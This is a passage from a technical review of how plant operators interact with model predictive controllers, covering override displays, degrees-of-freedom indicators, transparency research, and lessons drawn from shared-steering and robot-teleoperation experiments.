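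The second area is the gain table, with a small gauge next to each variable. The gauge marks the operator's limits and the wider range engineers allow, so a clamp appears as two short lines close together between two long ones. The table can also grey out variables that someone has dropped from control, or highlight those whose limits a user could relax to help the controller.

The third area lets an operator examine and change one variable. A trend plot shows the variable's past and predicted values, with bars along the top and bottom that thicken where an operator has tightened a limit, so an operator coming on shift can see when a clamp began. After entering a new limit, the operator can press "What If" to see the controller's new predictions, then "Enter" to apply the limit or "Restore" to go back. A log records the old and new values, the time and who made the change, and operators are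 encouraged to give a reason.

Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation much less complex to operate and help people understand it better. They present their work as a design case study, which can show how a display meets the needs found in the task analysis, but measuring the benefit would require operators to handle the same upsets with the old and new screens.

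Elnawawi's industry contacts said the product did not spread as widely as expected, although its designers had consulted users extensively. The designers had warned that some graphics might be hard to read and that one display might not represent so many relationships. Twenty years later, tables were still common in commercial MPC software.

### A degrees-of-freedom count that stays at zero

The Elucidator patent also describes a degrees-of-freedom indicator. It counts the MVs that are not at a limit, subtracts the CVs that are at a setpoint or limit, and changes colour if the result is negative. The indicator requires a complete gain matrix, which some plants do not have because it is costly to measure.

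The indicator would not detect most overrides in the small plant. Normally the optimizer keeps the expensive u2 at its low limit and uses u1 and u3 to hold both CVs, so the count is two minus two, or zero. If an operator lowers u1 by 1 and freezes it, u2 leaves its limit and the count stays at zero. The count also stays at zero if the operator instead raises u3 by 0.1 and freezes it, even though raising y1 by 0.1 then takes moves of +1 in u1 and −1 in u2, rather than +0.05 in both u1 and u3.

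The same is true of other plants. Elnawawi and colleagues point out that a controller with a linear optimizer normally has exactly as many MVs between their limits as CVs at theirs. The count therefore stays at zero until the controller can no longer hold everything, so it is a useful alarm but a poor measure of how much freedom is left.

A better count for this purpose would include every MV that operators have left available, even if the optimizer is holding it at a limit. In the small plant, this count would be one before the override and zero after either freeze. At zero, the operator would know that one more freeze would leave at least one CV uncontrolled. The count would be the same for the harmless freeze and the bad one, so the display also needs to show the moves that each freeze would cause.

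### Diagnosing the Burnaby controller

The catalytic cracker controller at Burnaby has 108 variables, counting measured disturbances. For each one, an engineer may need to see the current value, the target and two limits, which adds up to more than 400 trends. Elnawawi and colleagues developed displays to reduce this number, mainly for the engineers and operators who diagnose problems with the controller.

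One display shows the gain matrix as a grid that users can sort and filter, with green cells for positive gains and red cells for negative ones. The grid is easier to scan than a table of numbers, but like any gain matrix, it leaves out the other moves the optimizer makes to hold the controlled variables at their limits.

Engineers correct for this with a calculation called partial pivoting. Let G_a be the gains from the free MVs to the CVs at a target or limit, and G_h the gains from the fixed MVs to the same CVs. The free MVs then move by:

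Δu_free = G_a⁻¹ Δy − G_a⁻¹ G_h Δu_fixed

The second term is the compensation rule, and the first gives the response to a changed target or limit. In the small plant, u2 would move as follows:

| Change | u2 if u1 is frozen | u2 if u3 is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Target for y1 rises by 1 | +0.53 | −10 |
| Target for y2 rises by 1 | +0.53 | +10 |
| Operator raises the frozen MV by 1 | −1.05 | +20 |

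In the original gain matrix, u2 has positive gains to both CVs, so an operator reading it would expect u2 to rise whenever either target does. But with u3 frozen, a higher target for y1 makes u2 fall sharply. Elnawawi and colleagues also warn that pivoting can reverse the sign of a gain or reduce it to zero. An operator whose display shows only the original matrix could therefore mistake a correct move for a fault.

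Their new display, the Dynamic Constraint Map, has a row for each variable and a column for each moment in time. The colour of each cell shows whether the variable is between its limits, at its high or low limit, out of service, or one that the optimizer has given up trying to hold. To find the cause of a problem, the user:

1. Chooses a period that includes both normal and faulty operation.
2. Removes the variables whose status did not change.
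3. Groups the remaining variables that changed at similar times.
4. Looks up the gains between them and plots the likeliest causes.

Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrate the map on 32 hours of refinery data in which the cracker's feed target fell below its upper limit. Because they chose real faults and compared the map with the usual methods, the demonstration is more informative than a toy example would be. Finding out how much time the map saves would require testing it on people who do not already know the cause.

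The second step risks hiding forgotten clamps. An MV that an operator clamped three weeks ago may have been at the same limit for all 32 hours, so the user would remove it from the map. Elnawawi and colleagues advise checking the removed variables later. The colours also do not distinguish an MV at an operator's clamp from one at its normal limit. Adding the limit history from the Elucidator would help with both problems, because it would show a clamp however long ago someone set it.

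### Simulated plants and human subjects

Ranjan and Kaisare's *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* describes a simulated plant that researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras built to study how people work with MPC. Its two reactors and separator make a product that turns into an unwanted by-product if the reactors get too hot. The plant has nine measurements and nine valves. MPC controls the product's composition by sending temperature setpoints to PI loops on the reactors and the separator. The researchers can introduce disturbances and equipment failures.

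The operator uses screens like those in a real control room, including a table of the MPC controller's actions. The software logs every keystroke, click and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers or brain activity sensors. These records can show what the operator looked at before switching off the controller, but not directly what the operator understood.

The testbed would suit an experiment on partial overrides. Researchers could fix one reactor temperature, pause the simulation after a disturbance and ask participants which setpoints the controller can still move, why the other reactor's temperature changed and where the composition will settle. Half of the participants would have the table, and the other half would have a graphical display. Comparing students with experienced operators would also matter, because habits from years of single-loop control may be part of the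 difficulty.

*Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), a conference paper that builds on a framework by Ghosh and Bequette, simulates two ways for a person and MPC to divide the work. In one, the operator controls some of the outputs and MPC controls the rest. In the other, they share the same variables, and an adjustable weight influences how closely the controller follows the operator's suggested input.

The shared version makes situation awareness harder. Suppose the controller alone would set a flow of 10 and the operator suggests 6. With equal penalties on the squared distance from each, the flow becomes 8. If conditions change and the controller alone would now set 14, the flow rises to 10 although the operator's suggestion is still 6. A flow frozen at 6 would have stayed there. The display for a shared variable would therefore need to show the operator's suggestion, the flow the controller would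 set alone, and the relative weight of the two.

The simulations were meant for training operators. In a second study in the same paper, people ran a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for paints and glues. The study recreated the pressures of starting up and shutting down a plant, including floods of alarms and the need to pass information between shifts. It was an in-house laboratory experiment on how people make decisions in general, so it did not test the shared controller.

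### Whether showing more of the automation helps

The most relevant evidence that better displays help operators comes from *ecological* interfaces, which show how the physical process constrains its variables instead of listing each measurement separately. Laboratory studies had found that these interfaces improved monitoring and control. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested one with licensed operators in a full-scope petrochemical simulator, and the results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. Better displays could plausibly help with MPC too, though understanding a chemical process is a different task from understanding an optimizer that keeps changing its control strategy.

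Jamieson, who also worked on the Elucidator, later co-wrote a sceptical review of the broader claim that people work better with automation when they can see more of its workings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examines the tests of a prominent version of this claim, the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model. In this model, automation shows its current actions first, then its reasons, and then the outcomes it predicts, matching the three levels of situation awareness.

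In the tests, mostly on military tasks, performance sometimes improved as the model predicted and sometimes did not. Effects on workload were mostly weak or not statistically significant. Some experiments found a convincing effect on trust, while others found one only in part of the data. One experiment found small improvements on some measures of situation awareness itself, another found none, and three reported no measurements of it.

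Skraaning and colleagues also found that researchers had implemented the model inconsistently, putting different information at the same level. The results are therefore weak evidence both for the model and against any particular display. An experiment might fail because its display explained the wrong thing.

Hiding automation can be reasonable, but only if people do not have to step in when it goes wrong. In some fields, "transparent" describes technology so reliable that its users need not notice it and can attend to other things. The PID loops under an optimizer mostly work like this. But Skraaning and colleagues describe how the designers of an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately made it invisible in this sense, and the aircraft then had two fatal accidents.

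In a partial override, the operator has already stepped in, and the result depends on both the operator's actions and the optimizer's. That is a reason to show the operator the optimizer's moves. The mixed results of the experiments suggest limiting the display to information that could change the operator's decision, and testing each addition.

### What an override display should show

The display should show the mode of every variable and, for a manipulated variable that cannot move, what is stopping it. It should also show the actual value beside the requested one. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the classic warning. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a relief valve stuck open, but the control room had no indication of this and the operators believed it was closed.

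Each limit that an operator has changed needs an owner, a reason and an expiry time. The Elucidator's log records the first two. The expiry time could default to the end of the shift, when the incoming operator would either take over the limit or remove it. Where possible, a condition such as "until maintenance repairs the valve" is better than a time, since the next operator can check it.

An expired limit should prompt a review and stay in force until someone decides whether to remove it. If the control system released it automatically, the plant could make a large move with nobody watching. In the earlier example, releasing u1 after a week raised it by 8 units. Too many reminders would become nuisance alarms, so the system could remind operators first about limits with a high shadow price. In the hour of refinery operation that Vargan and colleagues analysed, the limit on CV 8 would have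 ranked far ahead of the rest.

Before the operator confirms an override, the display should show where every other variable will settle and which will move most. This preview would reveal substitutions and also the bad freeze in the small plant, because it would show u1 and u2 moving far in opposite directions for a small change in y1.

A preview can also make operators overconfident, because it uses the same model as the controller. In the small plant with u3 frozen, an error of about 5% in one gain doubled the moves the model predicted. The display should therefore keep the preview on screen after the override and flag any variable that goes well beyond it.

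These items differ in how far anyone has taken them:

| Information | Existing design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mode of each variable | Elucidator gauges, Dynamic Constraint Map | Design case study; demonstration on refinery data |
| Owner and reason for each limit | Elucidator change log | Design only |
| Expiry or release condition | None of the designs above | Advice derived from forgotten clamps |
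| Predicted moves before confirmation | Elucidator "What If" button | Design only |
| Remaining degrees of freedom | Elucidator indicator | Design only; the count needs changing for overrides |
| Actual moves compared with the preview | None of the designs above | Advice derived from the effect of model errors |

Jamieson's simulator study tested a whole interface for a different purpose, so it does not show which of these items would help. The limit record is the best one to start with because it needs no gain matrix and works equally well with MPC and a learned policy. A plant could also try it on one unit and count the clamps still in place a month later.

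## Conflicts of authority in shared driving and teleoperation

Researchers have rarely studied conflicts between an operator and a plant optimizer. They have more often studied drivers using steering assistants and people controlling robots remotely. These experiments measure things seldom recorded in plants, such as how hard a person pushes against the automation and how well they cope when it switches off.

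*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses a 1978 distinction between shared control, in which a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, and traded control, in which they take turns. Describing plants requires one more distinction, because an operator and an optimizer can both be active without ever moving the same valve.

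### Mixing and partition

In mixing, the person and the machine act on the same input, so something has to combine their commands. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_a

Here u_h is the human's command, u_a is the automation's, and α is the human's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver asks for +10 degrees of steering, the assistant for −5, and α is 0.6. The wheels turn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = +4 degrees. To get +10, the driver would have to ask for +20.

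Averaging the driver's and the assistant's commands can be worse than following either one. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the assistant steers right around it, equal weights send the car straight into it. Some designers therefore vary the weights. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person corrects a robot that runs a learned policy, and the software calculates separate weights for horizontal position, height and orientation. The person's share grows when the two commands differ more, when the policy is uncertain, or when the person pushes the control further. The software changes the weights gradually so that the person has time to react.

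In a partition, each party controls different inputs. In *Less Is More*, Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt mention a robot arm with six degrees of freedom, five controlled by the automation and one by the operator. Cruise control is another example, since the automation controls the speed while the driver steers. A plant override is also a partition. If an operator freezes u1 in the small plant, the human's share is 1 for u1 and 0 for u2 and u3.

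Separate inputs can still affect the same result. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the sideways acceleration is 1.9 m/s² at 50 km/h and 3.8 m/s² at 70 km/h. A cruise control that sets the higher speed makes steering much harder for the driver, even though it does not control the steering.

### Two forces on one steering wheel

Haptic shared control is a physical form of mixing. The driver and a motor both apply torque (turning force) to the same steering wheel, and the driver feels the motor's torque. Suppose the motor pulls towards −5 degrees with 0.2 newton metres for every degree the wheel is away from that angle. To hold the wheel at +10, the driver has to apply 3 newton metres for as long as the disagreement lasts, ignoring the wheel's own resistance. Unlike the averaging rule, this gives the driver the full +10, provided the designers made the motor weak enough for the driver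 to overpower.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of sharing control between a driver and automation. With an autopilot, the driver pressed a button to take control. With an active safety system, the automation took control when it predicted a collision. With haptic shared control, the driver needed no button and could take or give up control at any time by tensing or relaxing the arms.

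Haptic guidance can improve driving when the driver and the assistant agree. In an experiment by Mulder and Abbink, summarized in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), drivers who had 1.4 seconds before contact had a hit rate of 15.2% with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual steering. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* found that fixed-strength guidance reduced the torque drivers had to apply and adaptive guidance reduced it further.

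Lane changes are harder, because the assistant may still be following the old lane. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* shows this in a simulator. With a fixed planned path, the automation kept pulling the car back, and the driver had to push against it throughout the manoeuvre. The paper proposes moving the planned path when the driver steers away from it. A plant optimizer, by contrast, keeps its old targets until someone changes them.

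### Lane-keeping experiments

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the automation is wrong. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way road, overtaking slower traffic. In every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away. Each driver did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering whenever the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, and began gradually resuming control once the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

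With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, their peak torque was lower, and the car kept a longer minimum time to collision. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, but the researchers detected the driver's reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of it. They defined time to collision the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence, though it differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. Opposing torque, smoothness and distance from the planned path did not differ measurably.

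After each run, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions". The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measured behaviour but found only one, which was that drivers felt less understood the more they and the automation pushed against each other. The automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so this feeling depended on how well its movements happened to suit each person. Drivers also complained about abrupt takeovers and forces that opposed their intentions. George and colleagues recommend allocating authority clearly, but they consider their results preliminary because all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community.

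MPC can reduce the opposing force by predicting the driver. Rios Lazcano (2020), in *Model Predictive Control based Haptic Shared Steering System*, built a controller whose model includes the driver's steering intentions, arm muscles and reflexes. It recalculates its torque every hundredth of a second and looks 0.4 seconds ahead. One version had ordinary costs for leaving the centre of the lane and for large movements. The second version also had costs for the driver's predicted effort and for opposing the driver's actual torque. Nineteen Toyota engineers compared both with a commercial lane-keeping system in a simulator at 100 km/h:

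| | Commercial system | MPC, ordinary costs | MPC, extra costs for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver effort (squared torque, summed over the drive) | 177 | 51 | 79 |
| Typical distance from lane centre | 0.51 m | 0.29 m | 0.33 m |
| Time with opposing torques | 57% | 38% | 30% |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Drivers who ranked it best | 0 | 3 | 16 |

The commercial system steered most strongly towards the centre but kept to it least well, because drivers were pushing against it. However, its motor effort was also about 8 to 14 times that of the MPC versions, so a weaker commercial system might have achieved part of the improvement without any model of the driver. The two MPC versions are easier to compare. Most drivers preferred the one that opposed them less often, although they worked somewhat harder with it. All 19 drivers knew a lot about vehicle dynamics, and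 ordinary drivers might judge differently.

### When the assistance ends

Guidance that improves lane keeping can leave a driver worse off when it fails. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) simulated this with three model drivers who relied on the guidance to different degrees. Lane keeping suddenly worsened after the failure, most of all for the driver who relied most on the guidance. The result follows partly from an assumption that drivers keep steering for one second as if the guidance were still there. That assumption seems reasonable, but the simulation cannot show how quickly real people adjust.

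Bandwidth guidance can limit this reliance by applying force only when the car strays beyond a set tolerance. *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and De Winter, 2015) compared it with continuous guidance. A controlled variable with a range is similar, since the optimizer has to act on it only near a limit.

Whether assistance helps during a handover may depend on whether the driver or the system initiated the handover. Maggi, in a University of Leeds thesis, advises against assisting drivers who have just chosen to take control, because the assistance may cause steering conflicts. When the system had handed control back, assistance was extremely beneficial because the drivers had not been engaged in driving. A plant operator who freezes an input usually has a reason, like the drivers who chose to take control, while an operator whose control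 loop has dropped to manual after a sensor failure is more like the drivers who were handed it.

### Steering a robot from a distance

Kalliokoski and colleagues first built a telepresence robot (a camera on wheels that a remote user looks through) that returned to its own route as soon as the user stopped steering. Users described this as "fighting against the robot". *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version in which the user shifts the planned path to one side. The software adds this preference to the objective that the route planner minimizes, so the preference lasts after the user lets go of the joystick.

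Two simulator experiments with 20 people each compared the new version of shared control with a simple switch between manual and automatic driving. In the second experiment, participants also had to spot animals, because shared control should help most when people are busy. The two methods gave almost identical results, so although the new version may have removed the earlier problem, it did not improve on switching. Workload scores were 48.5 for shared control and 50.9 for switching in the first experiment, and 50.6 and 50.3 in the second. Completion times differed by no more than 11 seconds in about five minutes, and roughly half of the participants preferred each method.

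Chipalkatty and colleagues used MPC to let a person steer a robot while guaranteeing that it reaches a goal. At each step, their controller predicts the person's future joystick commands and finds the smallest changes to them that still bring the robot to one of several set goals. Ten people used it to guide a small robot to three goals in a given order, with an extra stop that the controller had no information about. The simplest of the three prediction methods assumed that the joystick would stay where it was. The other two fitted a model to the person's recent commands, and one of these also varied how far ahead it predicted.

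| Method | Average time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick assumed constant | 46.5 s | 30.7 |
| Manual control | 60.8 s | 51.4 |
| Fitted model, fixed horizon | 76.3 s | 51.4 |
| Fitted model, variable horizon | 77.1 s | 53.6 |

All ten people were fastest with the simplest prediction, and they were slower on average with the complex ones than with no assistance. Chipalkatty and colleagues explain that the prediction affects how the robot moves, which changes what the person does next, so a model fitted to past commands may no longer apply.

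Their formula suggests another explanation. Suppose the robot is 100 cm from a goal with five steps left, and the joystick asks for 10 cm per step. The constant prediction totals 50 cm, which is 50 cm short, so the controller adds 10 cm to each step and the robot moves 20 cm per step. If the joystick asks for 30 cm per step, the prediction overshoots by 50 cm, so the controller subtracts 10 cm from each step and the robot again moves 20 cm per step. With this method, the joystick only determines which goal the controller chooses, while the fitted models let the person's commands affect the path as well. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from the fact that choosing a destination is easier than steering, rather than from the simplicity of its predictions.

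### Who may change the level of autonomy

In other experiments, the person and the software could each switch a robot between manual and automatic driving. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) told participants that neither side had final authority. They compared a reactive switcher, which acted when the robot fell behind its expected progress, with a predictive one, which acted before the robot reached difficult ground. Each of the 14 people with usable data tried both.

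The experimenter counted a conflict when a person reversed the software's switch within two seconds. The reactive switcher caused 6.4 conflicts per run of about three minutes, and the predictive one caused 2.2. Nine people preferred the predictive switcher, one preferred the reactive one, and four felt no difference. Neither switcher was clearly faster. With the predictive switcher, people spent more time driving manually and took longer to answer questions in a second task than with the reactive one (10.4 seconds versus 7.9).

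The comparison gave the predictive switcher an advantage, because the researchers had programmed in which kind of trouble each part of the course contained, whereas a real robot would have to recognize it. The person who preferred the reactive switcher argued, with good reason, that its silly mistakes were easy to spot and correct, while the predictive one might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect". This problem is familiar from MPC in plants, where a correct compromise and a real fault can both look strange to the operator.

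Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, tested whether software should be able to change a robot's level of autonomy. Only the human could change it in one group of ten people, while the software could too in a second group of ten. Over five runs, the second group's trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5, and its ratings of mutual understanding rose from 4.15 to 4.8. The first group's ratings also rose, but not significantly, and average ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. In both groups, an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announced every switch, so the experiment cannot show how much these signals helped.

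Software can also ask for help instead of taking or keeping control. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 people do another task while supervising a robot that collected objects from shelves. Average trust was 7.0 on an 11-point scale after the robot asked for help, and 6.2 after a person interrupted it. People probably interrupt more often when they already distrust the robot, so the interruptions may not have caused the whole difference.

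### Contention over the same outputs

During a plant override, the operator and the optimizer control different inputs, but those inputs affect the same outputs through the gain matrix. Suppose the operator of the small plant thinks y1 is too high and lowers u1 by 1. The optimizer still has the old target for y1, so it compensates as before, mainly by raising u2 by 1.05, and y1 returns to where it was. The operator lowers u1 again, and the optimizer cancels the effect on y1 again.

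If u2 can rise by only 2.1, these two cuts use up its range. With equal weights on the two outputs, a third cut lowers both y1 and y2 by about 1. The first two cuts gave the operator good reason to think that u1 hardly affects y1, but the third takes full effect. A driver would have felt the opposing force from the start, whereas the operator has to notice u2 rising elsewhere on the screen.

The outcome here depends on how much range the other inputs have left, not on a fixed share α. That range changes with the weather, the feed and other people's clamps. The operator can avoid the conflict by lowering the target for y1 instead of lowering the input. Like the telepresence robot's new design, this includes the person's preference in the calculation, so the optimizer works towards it.

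Other differences limit what plants can learn from cars and robots:

| | Shared steering | Partly overridden plant |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a conflict to appear | Seconds or less | Minutes to hours |
| How the person notices it | Force in the hands | Numbers and trends on a screen |
| Variables | One steering angle | Often ten or more inputs, and more outputs |
| Errors | A collision cannot be undone | Off-specification product can often be reprocessed, but a fire or spill cannot be undone |

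The longer time scale in plants gives operators time to think, so quicker reactions, the main advantage of haptic control in the motorcyclist experiment, matter less. But it also means a conflict can continue after the operator who started it has left. At every change of shift, a new operator takes over while the previous operator's correction is still in force. None of these experiments had a second driver take over a car under those conditions.

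### Lessons for plant overrides

A visible signal of disagreement seems worth adopting. In a plant, the shadow price of the operator's limit is a rough equivalent of steering torque. With the input costs used earlier, lowering u1 by 1 costs the small plant about 3. A display could show that figure beside u1, with an arrow towards the value the optimizer would choose. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators would notice this as reliably as drivers notice a force. A mild signal would probably be better, since drivers in the steering experiments disliked strong opposition from the assistant even when it was meant to keep them in the lane.

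Gradual handover is useful in plants regardless of the driving results, because opening a clamp in stages limits the effect of errors in the optimizer's model, whatever the operator feels about it. The driving results suggest that a gradual return of authority is not enough on its own. In George and colleagues' traded control, the automation's torque built up slowly after each intervention, but some drivers still complained of abrupt takeovers and the effort of readjusting.

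The case for a known final authority rests more on argument than on experiment. Ramesh and colleagues observed frequent conflicts when neither side had final authority, but they did not run the same switchers with a person in charge. In most plants, the operator can already freeze an input and the optimizer cannot release it, which seems right. The case of an optimizer that switches itself off is less settled. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, write that operators should know who does what work and when. They also want automation to convey its limits if people cannot easily recognize them, and to clearly indicate when it stops. In a plant, the message should also name the override that left the optimizer without a solution.

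Other ideas have no comparable support in plants. An optimizer that runs out of inputs could prompt the operator to choose which output to give up, instead of applying a weight that an engineer set years ago. It could also loosen a target when the operator keeps pushing against it, as the adaptive steering controller reduces its torque. That would be riskier in a plant, because the operator may be pushing by mistake and the target may protect equipment. Predicting the operator's next move looks least promising, because the fitted models did badly even with a single joystick.

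Plants could begin by measuring how often such conflicts occur, since their records already contain operators' limit changes and the optimizer's moves. An engineer could count the occasions when an operator moved the same input in the same direction several times within a few hours while the optimizer cancelled the effect with other inputs. These cases would be worth investigating, although, like opposing torque on a steering wheel, they would not show whether the operator or the optimizer was right.
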